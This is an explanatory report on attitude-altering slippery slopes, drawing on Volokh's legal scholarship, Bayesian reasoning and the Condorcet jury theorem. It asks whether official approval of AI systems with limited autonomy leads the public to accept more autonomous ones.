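# Does Official Approval of One Step Make the Next Seem Acceptable? Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes and AI

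## The claim and the terms it uses

Someone making a slippery slope argument grants, at least for the sake of discussion, that a modest measure (step A) might be acceptable on its own, but opposes it because adopting it makes a further, bad measure (step B) more likely. For example, opponents of voluntary euthanasia warn that it will lead to doctors killing patients who cannot consent, and opponents of gun registration warn that it will lead to confiscation. Such arguments are common in law, politics and medical ethics, and many people dismiss them as fallacies.

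According to one version of the slippery slope argument, when a legislature, court or regulator allows something, people may conclude that it is right or safe and become more willing to accept the next, larger step. The American law professor Eugene Volokh named this the attitude-altering slippery slope in 2003. Governments now test AI models, issue permits for autonomous machines and use AI in their own offices, so the same process could lead people to assume that wider AI autonomy has been vetted when it has not.

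### One slope among several

Philosophers still disagree about what a slippery slope argument is and how many types there are (Stancu 2026, *Where do slippery slopes live*). In 1992, Douglas Walton listed four types, based on precedent, cause and effect, vague concepts, or a mixture of these.

A simpler division, between logical and empirical slopes, is more useful. The overview article *Slippery Slope Arguments* explains that in a logical slope, accepting A commits you to B because there is no morally relevant difference between them. A variant gets from A to B by tiny steps, each as acceptable as the one before. Philosophers widely agree that this variant is invalid. A speed limit of 28 or 32 miles an hour might do as well as 30, but it doesn't follow that 90 would. An empirical slope is a prediction about what people will do. It can come true even when the difference between A and B is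 clear, if enough people fail to act on that difference.

The attitude-altering slope is the empirical kind. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, *Harvard Law Review*, 2003) defines a slippery slope as any situation where decision A, which you might like, materially raises the probability that others will bring about decision B, which you oppose. A only has to make B more likely, not inevitable. Because others bring about B, you may see a clear line between A and B and still fear that other voters won't draw it there. If the vote is close, a shift among a minority of them is enough to bring about B.

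Someone deciding whether to support A therefore has to ask how much good A does, how bad B would be, and how far A raises the chance of B. Suppose, for illustration, that A does 10 units of good and B would do 200 units of harm. If A raises the chance of B by two percentage points, the expected harm is 4 units and A is still worth supporting. If A raises it by ten points, the expected harm is 20 units, which outweighs the good. Volokh adds that refusing A can carry risks too, including a political reaction that brings about B anyway.

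Most of the article is about how A might raise that chance. Apart from the attitude-altering slope, the main ways are cost-lowering slopes (A makes B cheaper to carry out), small change tolerance slopes (each step seems too minor to fight), political power slopes (A changes the size of the voting blocs) and political momentum slopes (a win for A's backers makes their next win easier). Gun registration could work in any of these ways. A register would show the police which houses to search. Burdensome paperwork might put people off buying guns, which would shrink the bloc that votes against confiscation. Neither requires anyone to change their mind about whether confiscation is right.

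In an attitude-altering slope, adopting step A changes what people believe is right or safe, and this change raises support for step B. Gun registration, for example, might lead people to see gun ownership as a privilege that the government grants and can withdraw. Volokh was not persuaded that this would happen. Only two of the mechanisms he listed for guns seemed fairly plausible to him: a register makes confiscation cheaper, and it gives the police legal grounds for searches.

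Confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but it could have done so through any of the mechanisms, or for reasons unrelated to registration. It is very hard to tell whether a later step would have happened without an earlier one, which is roughly why Volokh avoided detailed case studies. A series of increasingly bold laws is therefore weak evidence for an attitude-altering slope unless there is also evidence of what people believed before and after each one. Adopting a measure can also shift opinion against it, an effect called backlash. Registration, for example, might energise gun-rights groups, or work so badly that its own supporters turn against gun control.

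### From "is" to "ought"

Reasoning from "the law allows it" to "it is right" runs into an old objection. The Scottish philosopher David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that moral writers pass from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how. An "ought", he wrote, "expresses some new relation or affirmation", and he could not see how anyone could deduce it from premises of an entirely different kind. Pigden (2011), in *Hume on Is and Ought*, takes this as a point about logic: you can't get out of a valid deduction what you haven't put in. (The logician Arthur Prior showed that the rule has exceptions, but Pigden replies that in those cases the moral word is idle.)

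Lawyers have a related principle. The English jurist John Austin wrote in 1832 that "the existence of law is one thing; its merit and demerit another," a line quoted at the start of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism*. A statute that permits something makes it lawful but doesn't settle whether it is good.

So "Parliament permits this, therefore it is right" is not a valid argument. But if we add the premise "what Parliament permits is usually right", the conclusion becomes probable. That premise is a claim about Parliament's record, not a truth by definition, and the same claim could be true of one public body and false of another. Hume's passage may allow such reasoning. On one of the competing readings in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, he denied only that anyone can demonstrate moral conclusions, and left open whether good probable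 arguments can support them.

Volokh therefore distinguishes the is-ought fallacy from the is-ought heuristic. The fallacy is assuming that whatever the law allows must be proper. The heuristic is a rule of thumb that if the law allows or requires something, the reasons behind it are probably sound. Hume's point refutes the fallacy but not the heuristic, which remains reasonable as long as the public body in question deserves trust.

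With AI, much of the inference goes from one fact to another, so it doesn't cross Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". In "The agency tested this system, so it probably won't leak my data", the only issue is how good the evidence is. Calling the system "acceptable" does cross the gap, because somebody has to decide how much risk is too much.

### Two links

An attitude-altering slope depends on two effects. Approving step A must make A itself seem more acceptable, and it must also make step B seem more acceptable. When Volokh later serialised his article on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he wrote that people first conclude from a rule's existence that its justifications are probably sound, which may then lead them to accept other proposals that rest on the same justifications.

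Whether people accept the next step then largely depends on which justification they have in mind. Suppose a town council allows cafés to keep tables on the pavement until nine in the evening, and residents who had disliked the idea come to accept it, which is the first link. They may now accept tables until midnight if they think the council acted because street life is good for the town. But if they think it chose nine because children need to sleep, the same decision counts against midnight, and support for the later hour could fall while support for the earlier one rises. The inferred justification is the reason people think lay behind an approval, which may be broader than the reason actually given.

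The second link can also appear without the first. Residents who were always delighted with the tables can't like them any more than they do, but the council's vote might still persuade them that midnight is reasonable. Researchers therefore have to ask about both the enacted measure and the next one, because finding out whether people warmed to the first doesn't show whether their view of the next has changed.

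*Slippery Slope Arguments* describes an experiment by Corner, Hahn and Oaksford that bears on the second link. Participants judged whether a region deserved to be an Area of Outstanding Natural Beauty, based on the number of wild animal species that lived there. When the researchers told those who had said no that a region with a similar number of species had officially received the status, a significant number changed their minds. But the regions differed only in their number of species, so anyone could see how similar they were, and the researchers conceded that moral decisions are not like that.

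Even if both links hold, step B becomes law only if people act on what they now believe and legislators or officials respond.

### What autonomy means

AI researchers have no standard definition of an "agent", but the word usually means an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes autonomy, the capacity to operate without external guidance, as one of five dimensions on which such systems differ. A more concrete definition is more useful for a question about public approval, so in this report autonomy means how much an AI system does without a person checking or approving each action.

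An AI email assistant might draft a reply for you to read, correct and send, or it might write the reply and send it itself. The same model can run both versions, and the drafts may be identical, but only the first version gives you a chance to catch a mistake before the email is sent.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) build on this idea in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which sorts agents into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They hold that developers choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. An operator plans the work and asks the agent for help, as with the drafting assistant. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch.

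The scale has two complications. Feng and colleagues let the "user" be another AI system, so an agent whose work is approved by a second agent could be rated at a middle level even if no person ever checks it. By the definition given above, that agent has high autonomy. They also worry that human approvers will stop paying attention and approve everything, which would make the human check mostly nominal.

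The distinction between autonomy and capability matters a good deal for slippery slopes. A public body might approve a very capable model on the understanding that a person signs off on each action. Someone who remembers only that the model "was approved" could easily extend the approval to the same model without the sign-off.

### What each kind of approval asserts

Official approval here means any act by which a public body allows, certifies, or adopts something, or tests it without objecting. These acts differ greatly in what they commit the body to.

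When a legislature enacts a statute, it makes some conduct lawful or compulsory. Its members may have voted for it for different reasons, so the text alone is a poor guide to whether they thought it a good idea, or why. A court that upholds a measure decides only that it is consistent with the constitution or some other law, so a judge can uphold a statute and still think it foolish. Volokh noticed that people nonetheless tend to read "not unconstitutional" as "proper".

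A licence is an authority's permission for a particular holder to do a particular thing, usually on conditions. A certificate is the issuer's statement that a product or person met a stated standard. A test result is a report of how a system performed on certain tests at a certain time, and it carries no permission unless some rule attaches one. If a body tests a system and raises no objection, it has asserted very little, since it may have found nothing, looked in the wrong place, or had no power to object. When an agency buys or uses a system, it shows that its officials thought the system good enough for their own purpose at the price, but they may not have considered anyone else's purpose.

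The certificate that Feng and colleagues propose for AI agents shows how narrow such an assertion can be. A developer would submit a working agent, with evidence that it operates at a given level of autonomy and no higher. An outside body, such as a government agency, nonprofit or company, would run its own tests and then certify that level as a maximum. The certificate would apply only to one set of technical specifications and one operating environment. If the agent were given a new tool for editing databases, or moved from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, the developer would have to apply for renewal. The certificate would also not be a finding of safety. Feng and colleagues distinguish evidence that an agent stays within a level from evidence that it is safe, although they think the first can help support the second.

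Volokh wrote about legislatures and courts. He thought much of his analysis might also apply to administrative and executive decisions, but said he had not focused closely on them. Licences, certificates, government tests and government purchases are nearly all decisions of that kind, so applying his argument to AI requires separate evidence.

### The question about AI

When a public body approves an AI system with limited autonomy, do people come to believe that more autonomous systems have also passed scrutiny, and does that belief increase their support for those systems?

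A benefits office might adopt an assistant that drafts decision letters for a clerk to check and sign (step A), then later let the assistant decide cases and send the letters itself (step B). If the public accepts step B because "the government has already checked this thing", when the government checked only the drafting, the slope is attitude-altering. If people accept it because the drafts have been good for two years, they have learned from experience, and the approval had little effect on their view. If the office moves to step B because the software is already installed and the extra cost is small, the slope is cost-lowering. The assistant ends up sending the letters in all three cases, so they can be distinguished only with evidence about people's beliefs.

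The report first covers Volokh's reasons for expecting the effect, then a calculation of how far an approval ought to change a sensible person's view. It turns next to experiments, because researchers can change the legal status of an act and hold everything else fixed. It then looks at opinion surveys from before and after real changes in the law, which deal with laws people actually live under but make causes harder to separate. Next are studies of what people take an approval or certificate to mean, and finally the AI cases: government testing of models, permits for autonomous systems, and official use of AI.

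## Why an enacted measure may persuade people that the next is right

On many questions, people lack good information and firm opinions, so a new law can change what they want. Volokh accepts that slippery slopes would be unlikely if voters had both. For example, if every voter knew exactly how much gun control they wanted, they would back new restrictions only until the law reached that level, so a modest first step would be unlikely to lead to a drastic one.

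Some campaigners count on this. In 1996 the American newspaper columnist Charles Krauthammer, who favoured a total ban on guns, supported a ban on assault weapons although he expected it to have little practical effect. Its real purpose, he wrote, was to "desensitize the public to the regulation of weapons" before their eventual confiscation. The word "desensitize" doesn't explain why a law about assault weapons would change anyone's view of handguns.

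### The law as evidence

One explanation is that people commit the is-ought fallacy by assuming that anything the law allows must be right. If enough people do this, every enacted measure gains support regardless of its merits, and campaigners can use that support to argue for the next one.

Volokh also has a more charitable explanation. Suppose you ask someone who knows little about drugs whether peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, is dangerous. They know it is illegal in the United States. They might reason that Congress probably consulted experts, presumably banned peyote because it thought the drug dangerous, and is right most of the time, so peyote probably is dangerous. This is the is-ought heuristic, and it is a sensible way to answer the question. A week of reading about pharmacology would produce a better answer, but people who never plan to take peyote have little reason to do that.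 Choosing not to study a question because the answer isn't worth the effort is called rational ignorance.

A person's answer about peyote depends on guesses about how often Congress is right and why it banned the drug. If Congress banned peyote to look tough on crime, the ban is poor evidence that peyote is dangerous, even if Congress is reliable on other matters.

Volokh thinks people may also defer on questions of value. Few people have a worked-out theory of when the police should be allowed to search someone, so they may adopt the Supreme Court's view on the assumption that the Justices usually get such questions right. This deference is harder to justify than in the peyote case, because Congress can find out things about a drug that most voters don't know, but it is less obvious that judges know better than anyone else how much privacy is worth.

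There is some evidence that people do defer on contested political questions. Volokh cites a survey from Paul Sniderman and Thomas Piazza's *The Scar of Race* (1993), in which Americans' support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43% to 57% when respondents heard that Congress had enacted them. That is a large effect for one sentence of information, and it supports the first link. But the figures cover only the enacted measure, so they don't show whether anyone became more willing to accept a further one.

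People may also defer for reasons other than a lack of information. Most people want to believe their legal system is fair, and Volokh suggests that this makes them readier to trust its decisions. He quotes James Bryce, a British observer of American politics, who wrote that a citizen who feels he ought to obey the majority "naturally prefers to think that which he obeys to be right". Someone who defers for this reason isn't weighing the legislature's record, so they might keep deferring to a legislature that is often wrong.

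Support for a prohibition can grow when people break it. If many people ignore a drug ban, voters may support tougher enforcement because they want to persist with the policy, a tendency Volokh calls the persistence heuristic. The ban's existence also persuades some of them that the drug ought to be illegal, giving them a second reason to support tougher enforcement.

### A ruling on telephone records

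Volokh's main example of the heuristic in politics concerns surveillance. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the US Supreme Court let police without a warrant use a pen register, a device that records the phone numbers a person dials. In 2001, after the September 11 attacks, Congress considered the Patriot Act. On some readings, the bill would let the government track which email addresses a person wrote to and which web pages they visited, also without a warrant.

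Both sides argued by comparison with the telephone. Supporters described the new power as a pen register for the internet, and therefore acceptable. Opponents, including Volokh himself, replied that a list of the web pages someone visits reveals what they are reading about, which a list of the phone numbers they call does not. Few people argued that the 1979 ruling was wrong. Few asked whether pen registers were a good idea, even though the Court had decided only that the Constitution didn't forbid them.

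The Court had given three reasons. Phone numbers reveal little about what people say on a call. Callers don't expect the numbers to stay secret, because their bills list their long-distance calls and they know that the phone company keeps records to check for fraud and trace nuisance calls. And anyone who voluntarily gives information to a company can't expect it to remain private.

The reason about phone bills doesn't apply well to the internet. Volokh points out that internet providers didn't charge by the web page, send customers a list of the sites they had visited, or check those sites to see whether someone was running a business from a home account. Anyone who remembered this part of the ruling had good grounds for rejecting the comparison, but Volokh says that part didn't come up in the 2001 debate. People treated the ruling as if it rested only on the other two reasons, which made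 it apply to far more than telephones.

This is good evidence that an old ruling can set the terms of a later argument, but weaker evidence that the ruling changed anyone's mind. Volokh was describing what advocates said. An opponent of internet tracking who privately thought the 1979 ruling was wrong might have kept quiet, since it is easier to argue that an established precedent doesn't apply than to overturn it. Other people may have decided for themselves that lists of phone numbers were harmless.

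### The reason people remember

The forgotten reason matters because support for step A carries over to step B only if people think the same reason supports both. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2003) describes slippery slopes as "slopes of arguments", on which accepting one practical argument makes people more likely to accept another.

Suppose a city installs cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights, and residents conclude that the cameras must be a good idea. Some residents might think the principle is that the government may use cameras to enforce traffic laws if it photographs only people who are breaking those laws. Others might think it is that the government may record anything people do in public. If the city later proposes cameras on every street to deter crime, only the broad principle supports the plan. As with the café tables, the effect on the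 later vote depends on which justification people infer.

This gives people who like step A a reason to worry. If you approve of red-light cameras, you won't mind your neighbours coming to approve of them too, but you may mind a great deal if their reason also covers street surveillance. Volokh thinks opposing A on these grounds can make sense even if the broad reading is fairly unlikely to lead to B, provided B is bad enough.

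One reason people might settle on the broad reading is that they forget the debate over a law while the law remains in force. When the city installs the cameras, newspapers may be full of assurances that the cameras photograph only lawbreakers. Ten years later people have forgotten the assurances, and supporters of street surveillance can cite the cameras as a precedent for whatever principle suits them. Volokh also points to people's "bias in favor of simple principles", a phrase from the law professor Frederick Schauer's article *Slippery Slopes* (1985).

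Volokh measured how often one qualification gets lost. In 1919 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that free speech would not protect a man "falsely shouting fire in a theater, and causing a panic". Volokh searched an archive of American news for variants of the phrase and got 333 results from before 2002. Only 72 included the word "falsely", so roughly four out of five left it out, although a few of the results weren't about free speech. Holmes's example concerns a dangerous lie, but without "falsely" it becomes a general argument for restricting speech that upsets people. Volokh found speakers using it against a student anarchy club and a Ku Klux Klan rally.

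Stating a ruling's limits clearly doesn't always prevent people from reading it too broadly. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed a performer to sue a television station that had broadcast his entire act. The Court stressed that it was not ruling on the more common claims over the use of someone's name or likeness, but courts have regularly cited the case as if it had approved those claims too. Volokh attributes misreadings like this partly to rational ignorance, but that explanation seems incomplete here, since reading rulings closely is part of a judge's job. The side that benefits from a broad reading also has a reason to overlook the limits, which may explain some of the misreadings.

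Even people who remember a limit may not find it persuasive. Suppose the Supreme Court held that the government may punish racist, sexist and religiously bigoted insults, but no others. The ruling might convince a later judge that insults deserve punishment, but the judge might see no good reason to single out those kinds. Volokh thinks this may help explain why the Court has refused to create exceptions for profanity, flag burning and outrageous parody. In each case the Justices could have drawn a line, but they doubted that it would be defensible.

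### How laws add up

People often form an impression of a whole body of law rather than of one statute or ruling, and that broader impression leaves out even more detail.

Sometimes the summary is a rule with exceptions. For example, American police need a warrant to search someone, except in certain circumstances. One or two exceptions probably do little to weaken people's belief in the rule, especially if they seem necessary. But as exceptions accumulate, some people will conclude that there isn't much of a rule left. In 1991, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the warrant requirement had become "so riddled with exceptions that it was basically unrecognizable".

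Whether the exceptions share a rationale matters, as well as how many there are. If they all deal with emergencies, people can still remember the rule as "get a warrant unless there's no time", but they can't simplify it that way when each exception has its own rationale. Volokh therefore suggests a presumption against new exceptions, particularly those that don't fit an existing pattern, though a strong enough reason can overcome it.

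In other cases people extract one principle from several laws and drop the limits in those laws. Volokh's example is intellectual property. Copyright stops you from publishing someone else's words but not from using their facts and ideas. Trademark law restricts certain words and symbols in advertisements but not in newspaper articles. The right of publicity stops advertisers, but not biographers or novelists, from using a celebrity's name without permission. The Supreme Court upheld laws of this kind against free speech challenges partly because they had such limits.

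Someone who learns about all three laws is told three times that the government can give people ownership of words and symbols, but hears about each limit only once, because the limits differ from law to law. So they remember the shared idea but not the limits. In 1979 a federal appeals court rejected a free speech defence in a trademark case, saying that the right to free speech doesn't entitle anyone to override intellectual property rights, as if calling something property settled the matter. Volokh thinks this way of thinking made it easier for people to accept proposals to ban flag burning, or to stop people from sharing facts about others, on the ground that someone owned the flag or the facts. He admits that some advocates may have used the property argument only because it was convenient, but they presumably expected it to persuade someone.

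Judges also reason from accumulated laws, and we can check this because they publish their reasons. In 1970 the Supreme Court had to decide whether maritime law allowed claims for wrongful death. No statute required the Court to allow them, but every state had passed a law allowing such claims in other settings. The Court allowed the claim, holding that this legislation "carries significance beyond the particular scope of each of the statutes involved".

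The Vermont Supreme Court went further in *Baker v. State* (1999), which required the state to give same-sex couples the legal benefits of marriage. The state had argued that children benefit from having both a mother and a father. The court replied that this could hardly be Vermont's policy, since the legislature had allowed same-sex couples to adopt in 1996. It also cited the state's laws against discrimination and hate crimes. Five years earlier, a Kentucky newspaper had called it "arrant nonsense" to think that a hate crime law would lead to acceptance of gay marriage.

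Volokh grants that the Vermont court might have reached the same result without those laws. Judges, unlike voters, also have a reason to follow legislatures, because legislatures have a democratic mandate and courts generally lack one. Still, the judges in these cases, who are trained to read laws, inferred a principle broader than any of the laws they drew on.

### When the next step starts to look moderate

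A new law can also make the next one look less extreme. Before any handgun law passes, the main options might be no ban, a ban on small, cheap handguns, and a ban on all handguns, and the last looks drastic. Once the ban on cheap handguns is in force, "no ban" may drop out of the discussion and a ban on all firearms may enter it, which would make the ban on all handguns the middle option.

People tend to find an option more attractive when it lies between two others, a tendency Simonson and Tversky named extremeness aversion in 1992. In one experiment, as Volokh reports it, one group judged whether a low-end or a mid-level camera was the better deal, and 50% chose the mid-level model. Another group saw the same two cameras plus a high-end one, and preferred the mid-level camera to the low-end one by more than two and a half to one. It is hard to see why adding an expensive camera should make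 the mid-level one better value than the cheap one, though it might reasonably draw buyers away from either. In a 1996 study, Tversky, Mark Kelman and Yuval Rottenstreich found the same effect in the decisions of mock juries.

If voters behave like the camera buyers, passing A could increase support for B without persuading anyone that A was right. Nobody in the experiment had approved any of the cameras. The effect may not require A to pass, since campaigners could make a handgun ban look moderate by proposing a ban on all firearms. A rise in support for B after A becomes law could therefore come from the law's influence or from a change in the range of options, so researchers who want to isolate the law's influence have to keep the options the same.

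### When the effect should be stronger

Volokh makes four conjectures about when attitude-altering slopes are more likely. He calls them "unproven, but I think plausible". All four depend on the assumption that people look to the law because they lack information of their own.

Volokh expects a stronger effect when many people, or at least enough to swing a vote, don't already feel strongly about the subject. This group can be large even on a subject as heated as same-sex marriage. In a November 2004 poll cited in *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes* (Volokh, 2005), 46% of Americans favoured or opposed it without strong feelings, while 36% were strongly opposed and 14% strongly in favour.

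The effect should also be stronger among pragmatists than among ideologues. A devout Marxist or a Christian fundamentalist already has a system of beliefs that answers most political questions, so has little need for the government's opinion. Pragmatists, who weigh each case on its facts, may treat the government's judgment as evidence.

Trust should also matter. If the public sees a certain kind of law as a favour to a special interest, passing it gives people no evidence that it is a good idea, so few will change their minds because of it.

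Finally, Volokh expects people to defer more on questions that seem complicated or call for expertise. He therefore warns that if a legislature replaces a simple rule with a complicated one, voters may stop trying to judge the subject for themselves, which would make later slippery slopes on that subject more likely.

These conjectures can be used to test the explanation behind them. If people with firm opinions, or people who distrust the legislature, are swayed by a new law as easily as others, then they aren't using the law to fill a gap in their knowledge. That would make Bryce's explanation, that people like to think well of what they have to obey, more plausible.

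The conjectures are also in some tension with the idea of inferred justification, because someone who trusts an expert body enough to accept its reasons for A should also trust its reasons for stopping at A. If a legislature consulted experts and then allowed cameras only at traffic lights, perhaps the experts thought cameras elsewhere were a bad idea. The slope works only if people notice the approval but miss or discount the limit, which rational ignorance makes possible but doesn't guarantee.

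### Objections

In his article on same-sex marriage, Volokh answers three common objections to slippery slope arguments. His running example is the claim that legalising same-sex marriage would lead to legal polygamy, a prediction he doubted for political reasons.

One objection is that the argument is insincere, because most people who make it oppose same-sex marriage anyway. Volokh replies that they are addressing listeners who don't oppose it. In a 2005 Gallup poll, 92% of Americans considered polygamy morally wrong, and many of them had no firm objection to same-sex marriage. Warning those people about a consequence they would dislike is honest if the speaker believes the warning. The speaker's motives also don't affect whether the prediction is correct.

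A more serious objection is that if we can tell A and B apart now, we can also tell them apart later. The legal philosopher Wibren van der Burg argued in 1991 that people who trust their democracy's checks and balances usually trust it to correct later mistakes, so they needn't refuse a good first step. Volokh answers that the majority may still be able to stop B but no longer want to. You may still see the difference between same-sex marriage and polygamy, but other voters may not, especially if they supported same-sex marriage because they believed that everyone has a right to marry whomever they choose. Voters who supported it because they thought marriages between two people are good for society have no such reason to accept polygamy.

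The historical record is mixed. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on contraceptives on the ground of married couples' privacy. When Justice Hugo Black asked at the hearing whether the same argument would invalidate abortion laws, Justice Byron White suggested that abortion was "a rather different problem". By 1972 the Court had extended the right to unmarried couples, and in 1973 it relied on both rulings to establish a right to abortion, with White dissenting. On the other hand, the Tennessee Supreme Court warned in 1872 that recognising an interracial marriage from another state would require it to recognise incestuous and polygamous marriages too, but American courts later accepted interracial marriage and readily refused the other two.

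We can learn little about attitudes from either case. The Justices were building on precedent, and Volokh acknowledges that changing views about sex might have caused all the rulings without one causing the next.

In a passage that Volokh quotes, Schauer made a related point about people's own future judgment. Someone trying to quit smoking keeps no cigarettes in the house, even though they already know they shouldn't smoke. Similarly, people who write legal principles may foresee times when they won't be willing or able to apply a distinction they now understand. Volokh sets this possibility aside and considers only the risk that other people will fail to draw the line.

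David Enoch (2001) argues in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* that such arguments can undermine themselves. They rely on our being bad at sticking to distinctions, but then we will also be bad at distinguishing good slippery slope arguments from bad ones, so we shouldn't use them at all. Volokh responds to worries like this by saying that voters can use rules of thumb and take cues from interest groups that have studied the question. That helps only if voters know which groups to trust, and groups that raise money by warning of disaster aren't ideal judges of how likely it is.

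Volokh thinks the remaining objection is short-sighted. It holds that we should judge each proposal on its own merits, because blocking a good law out of fear of what others might do later shows distrust of our fellow citizens. But a law's consequences include how other people react to it, including how they vote afterwards. We wouldn't admire someone who wanted to bring back Prohibition because banning alcohol was good "on its own merits" and refused to consider whether other people would set up a black market. Judges are in a different position, since they may have a duty to decide a case correctly even if later courts misuse the decision.

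The philosopher Hugh LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, makes a different complaint, that Volokh's definition covers every argument that an act will have bad consequences. He reserves "slippery slope" for slides that happen through a series of small, similar steps. More importantly, he argues that slippery slope arguments are either weak or unnecessary. If a counsellor tells a recovering alcoholic not to have even one drink, the advice is persuasive because of the client's record of relapses. The counsellor doesn't need to talk about slopes when there is such evidence, and is merely playing on fear when there isn't.

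LaFollette is right that slippery slope arguments must rest on evidence, and specifying a mechanism makes it clearer what evidence to look for. Researchers can use a survey to test whether people who learn that one law has passed become more supportive of another, whereas the general claim that a law is "the start of a slippery slope" is nearly impossible to test. Volokh himself says that bare warnings about slopes deserve their bad reputation, and he ends his article by calling for psychological and historical research.

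### Learning or desensitization

LaFollette also objects to the assumption in slippery slope arguments that the slope leads somewhere worse. He quotes an American preacher who argued in 1846 that enslaved people should not be freed because black men might then become governors and judges. LaFollette accepts that small changes did lead to larger ones, but says the preacher was wrong to think the larger ones would be bad. Many white Americans could see that racism was wrong only after they had taken a few small steps away from it. He thinks slippery slope arguments encourage what Schauer called "undifferentiated risk aversion", a fear of change as such.

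Volokh agrees that a change in attitudes may be a good thing. Suppose most people in a country oppose a broad market in human organs, but change their minds after a limited one works well. You could call this learning, but someone who still thinks selling organs is wrong could call it desensitization, and say that the sight of happy patients had led voters to overlook the moral harm. The two could agree about every fact, including how far opinion had moved and why, and still disagree about whether the broad market is bad.

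So the choice of word won't settle whether to support A. Volokh proposes that someone who opposes B should still welcome the experiment if they have some reason to doubt their own view of B and are fairly confident that, if the experiment persuades other people, it will persuade them too. Someone merely curious about organ markets can meet both conditions, but someone who objects to them on principle probably can't, because no number of successful transplants would answer the objection.

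In the organ market case, unlike the peyote case, voters have seen results. Results are usually better evidence than a legislature's approval alone, but people can misread them too. The Brady Act, a 1993 American law, required background checks on people buying guns from dealers. The Clinton administration cited falling gun crime and more than 500,000 blocked purchases as proof that the law worked. But some of the people turned away could have bought guns illegally, and crime might have fallen for other reasons. In a 2000 study, Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook compared homicide and suicide rates, and their results suggested that the law had made no measurable difference to either.

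In what Volokh calls the erroneous evaluation slippery slope, a measure gets credit for an improvement it didn't cause, and voters then support a stronger version. The risk is greater if the measure's benefits are easier to see than its drawbacks, or if the people who judge its success also campaigned for it. Opponents of the stronger version have more bargaining power while the first measure is still under debate, so Volokh suggests that they insist on a sound evaluation of the first measure as part of the deal.

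## How much an approval should change a belief

Someone who uses the is-ought heuristic treats an official approval as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on the approver's record, especially on how often it lets bad measures through. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how far the approval should move you:

odds after the approval = odds before the approval × likelihood ratio

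The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 50% belief has odds of 1 to 1 and a 75% belief has odds of 3 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the share of acceptable things the approver passes divided by the share of unacceptable things it passes.

Suppose a regulator allows electric scooters on cycle paths (step A). Before the decision, you had no idea whether this was acceptable, so your belief started at 50%. Judging by its past decisions, the regulator approves 90% of acceptable measures and 30% of unacceptable ones. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3, so your odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, and you should now be 75% confident that A is acceptable.

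A stricter regulator that passed only 30% of acceptable measures and 10% of unacceptable ones would have the same ratio, so its approval should change your belief just as much. "Acceptable" also has to mean acceptable by your own standards. If you care mainly about cyclists' safety and the regulator cares mainly about traffic jams, it may pass many measures you find unacceptable, so its approval should change your belief less than it would for a neighbour who also cares mainly about traffic jams.

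### From the first step to the next

Suppose someone then proposes allowing scooters on ordinary roads (step B). You think B is 60% likely to be acceptable if A is, and 20% likely if A isn't, since scooters might be wrong for cycle paths only because the paths are narrow. Before the approval, your belief in B should have been 40%, halfway between those figures. Afterwards it should be 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%.

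So approving A can give people a good reason to think better of B, and an attitude-altering slope needn't involve a mistake. But the approval is a weaker reason to think better of B than of A. The gap between the two conditional figures is 40 points, so belief in B rises by 40% of the rise in belief in A. That is 10 percentage points when belief in A rises by 25. Even if you became certain that A was acceptable, your belief in B would reach only 60%.

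Sometimes an approval shouldn't change your belief in B at all. Suppose the regulator approved scooters on cycle paths after checking only whether two of them can pass each other there. That might have been your worry, so your belief in A should rise. But roads are wide, and the result has no bearing on whether scooters belong among lorries, so the gap is zero and your belief in B stays at 40%. Advertisers face the same limit. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) note that the basketball player LeBron James gives an expert endorsement when he wears a brand of athletic shoes, but that his endorsement may count for less with unrelated products.

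Bilz and Nadler (2009), in *Law, Psychology, and Morality*, suggest a way to investigate whether people respect this limit. American law forbids some insider trading but allows people to trade on a secret they happen to overhear. If the ban also made people disapprove of this legal trading, it would have changed their moral views about conduct it doesn't cover. Behaviour alone is harder to interpret, because people might avoid legal trades for fear of being investigated or because they don't know what the ban covers.

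### A legislature as a pool of information

A likelihood ratio of 3 could make sense for approval by a regulator with engineers on its staff, but it is harder to justify for approval by a legislature whose members know no more about scooters than you do.

Dharmapala and McAdams (2003), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem and the Expressive Function of Law*, answer that a vote can pool what the members know. They rely on a theorem by the 18th-century French mathematician Condorcet. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, the majority of a large enough group will almost certainly be right. For example, if 101 legislators each have a 55% chance of judging a measure correctly, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. That gives the vote a likelihood ratio of roughly 5, compared with about 1.2 for a single member's judgment.

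The model predicts that citizens will revise their beliefs about whatever a law addresses, and change their behaviour, even if nobody enforces the law. The slides *Is there an "informative" function of law?* describe an online experiment designed to test this. *Is there an “informative” function of law?* (2018) distinguishes the effect from deterrence and from people's sense that the law is legitimate.

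The theorem can easily overstate the evidence that a vote provides. By the same arithmetic, in a body of 435 members, the size of the US House of Representatives, the majority would be right about 98% of the time and the likelihood ratio would be more than 50. Few observers of the House would trust it that much. The weak point is the theorem's assumption that members vote independently. If every member votes as one party leader instructs, and the leader is right 55% of the time, the ratio is only 1.2 and your belief in A should go from 50% to 55%.

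Dharmapala and McAdams begin with legislators who vote sincerely, then consider those who vote strategically, want to be seen taking a position, or face lobbyists. The Condorcet Jury Theorem also assumes that voters are "more likely than not" to be right. The mathematician Paul Edelman accepts the theorem but shows that its meaning for law depends on how one models that probability (Edelman, in *On Legal Interpretations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*).

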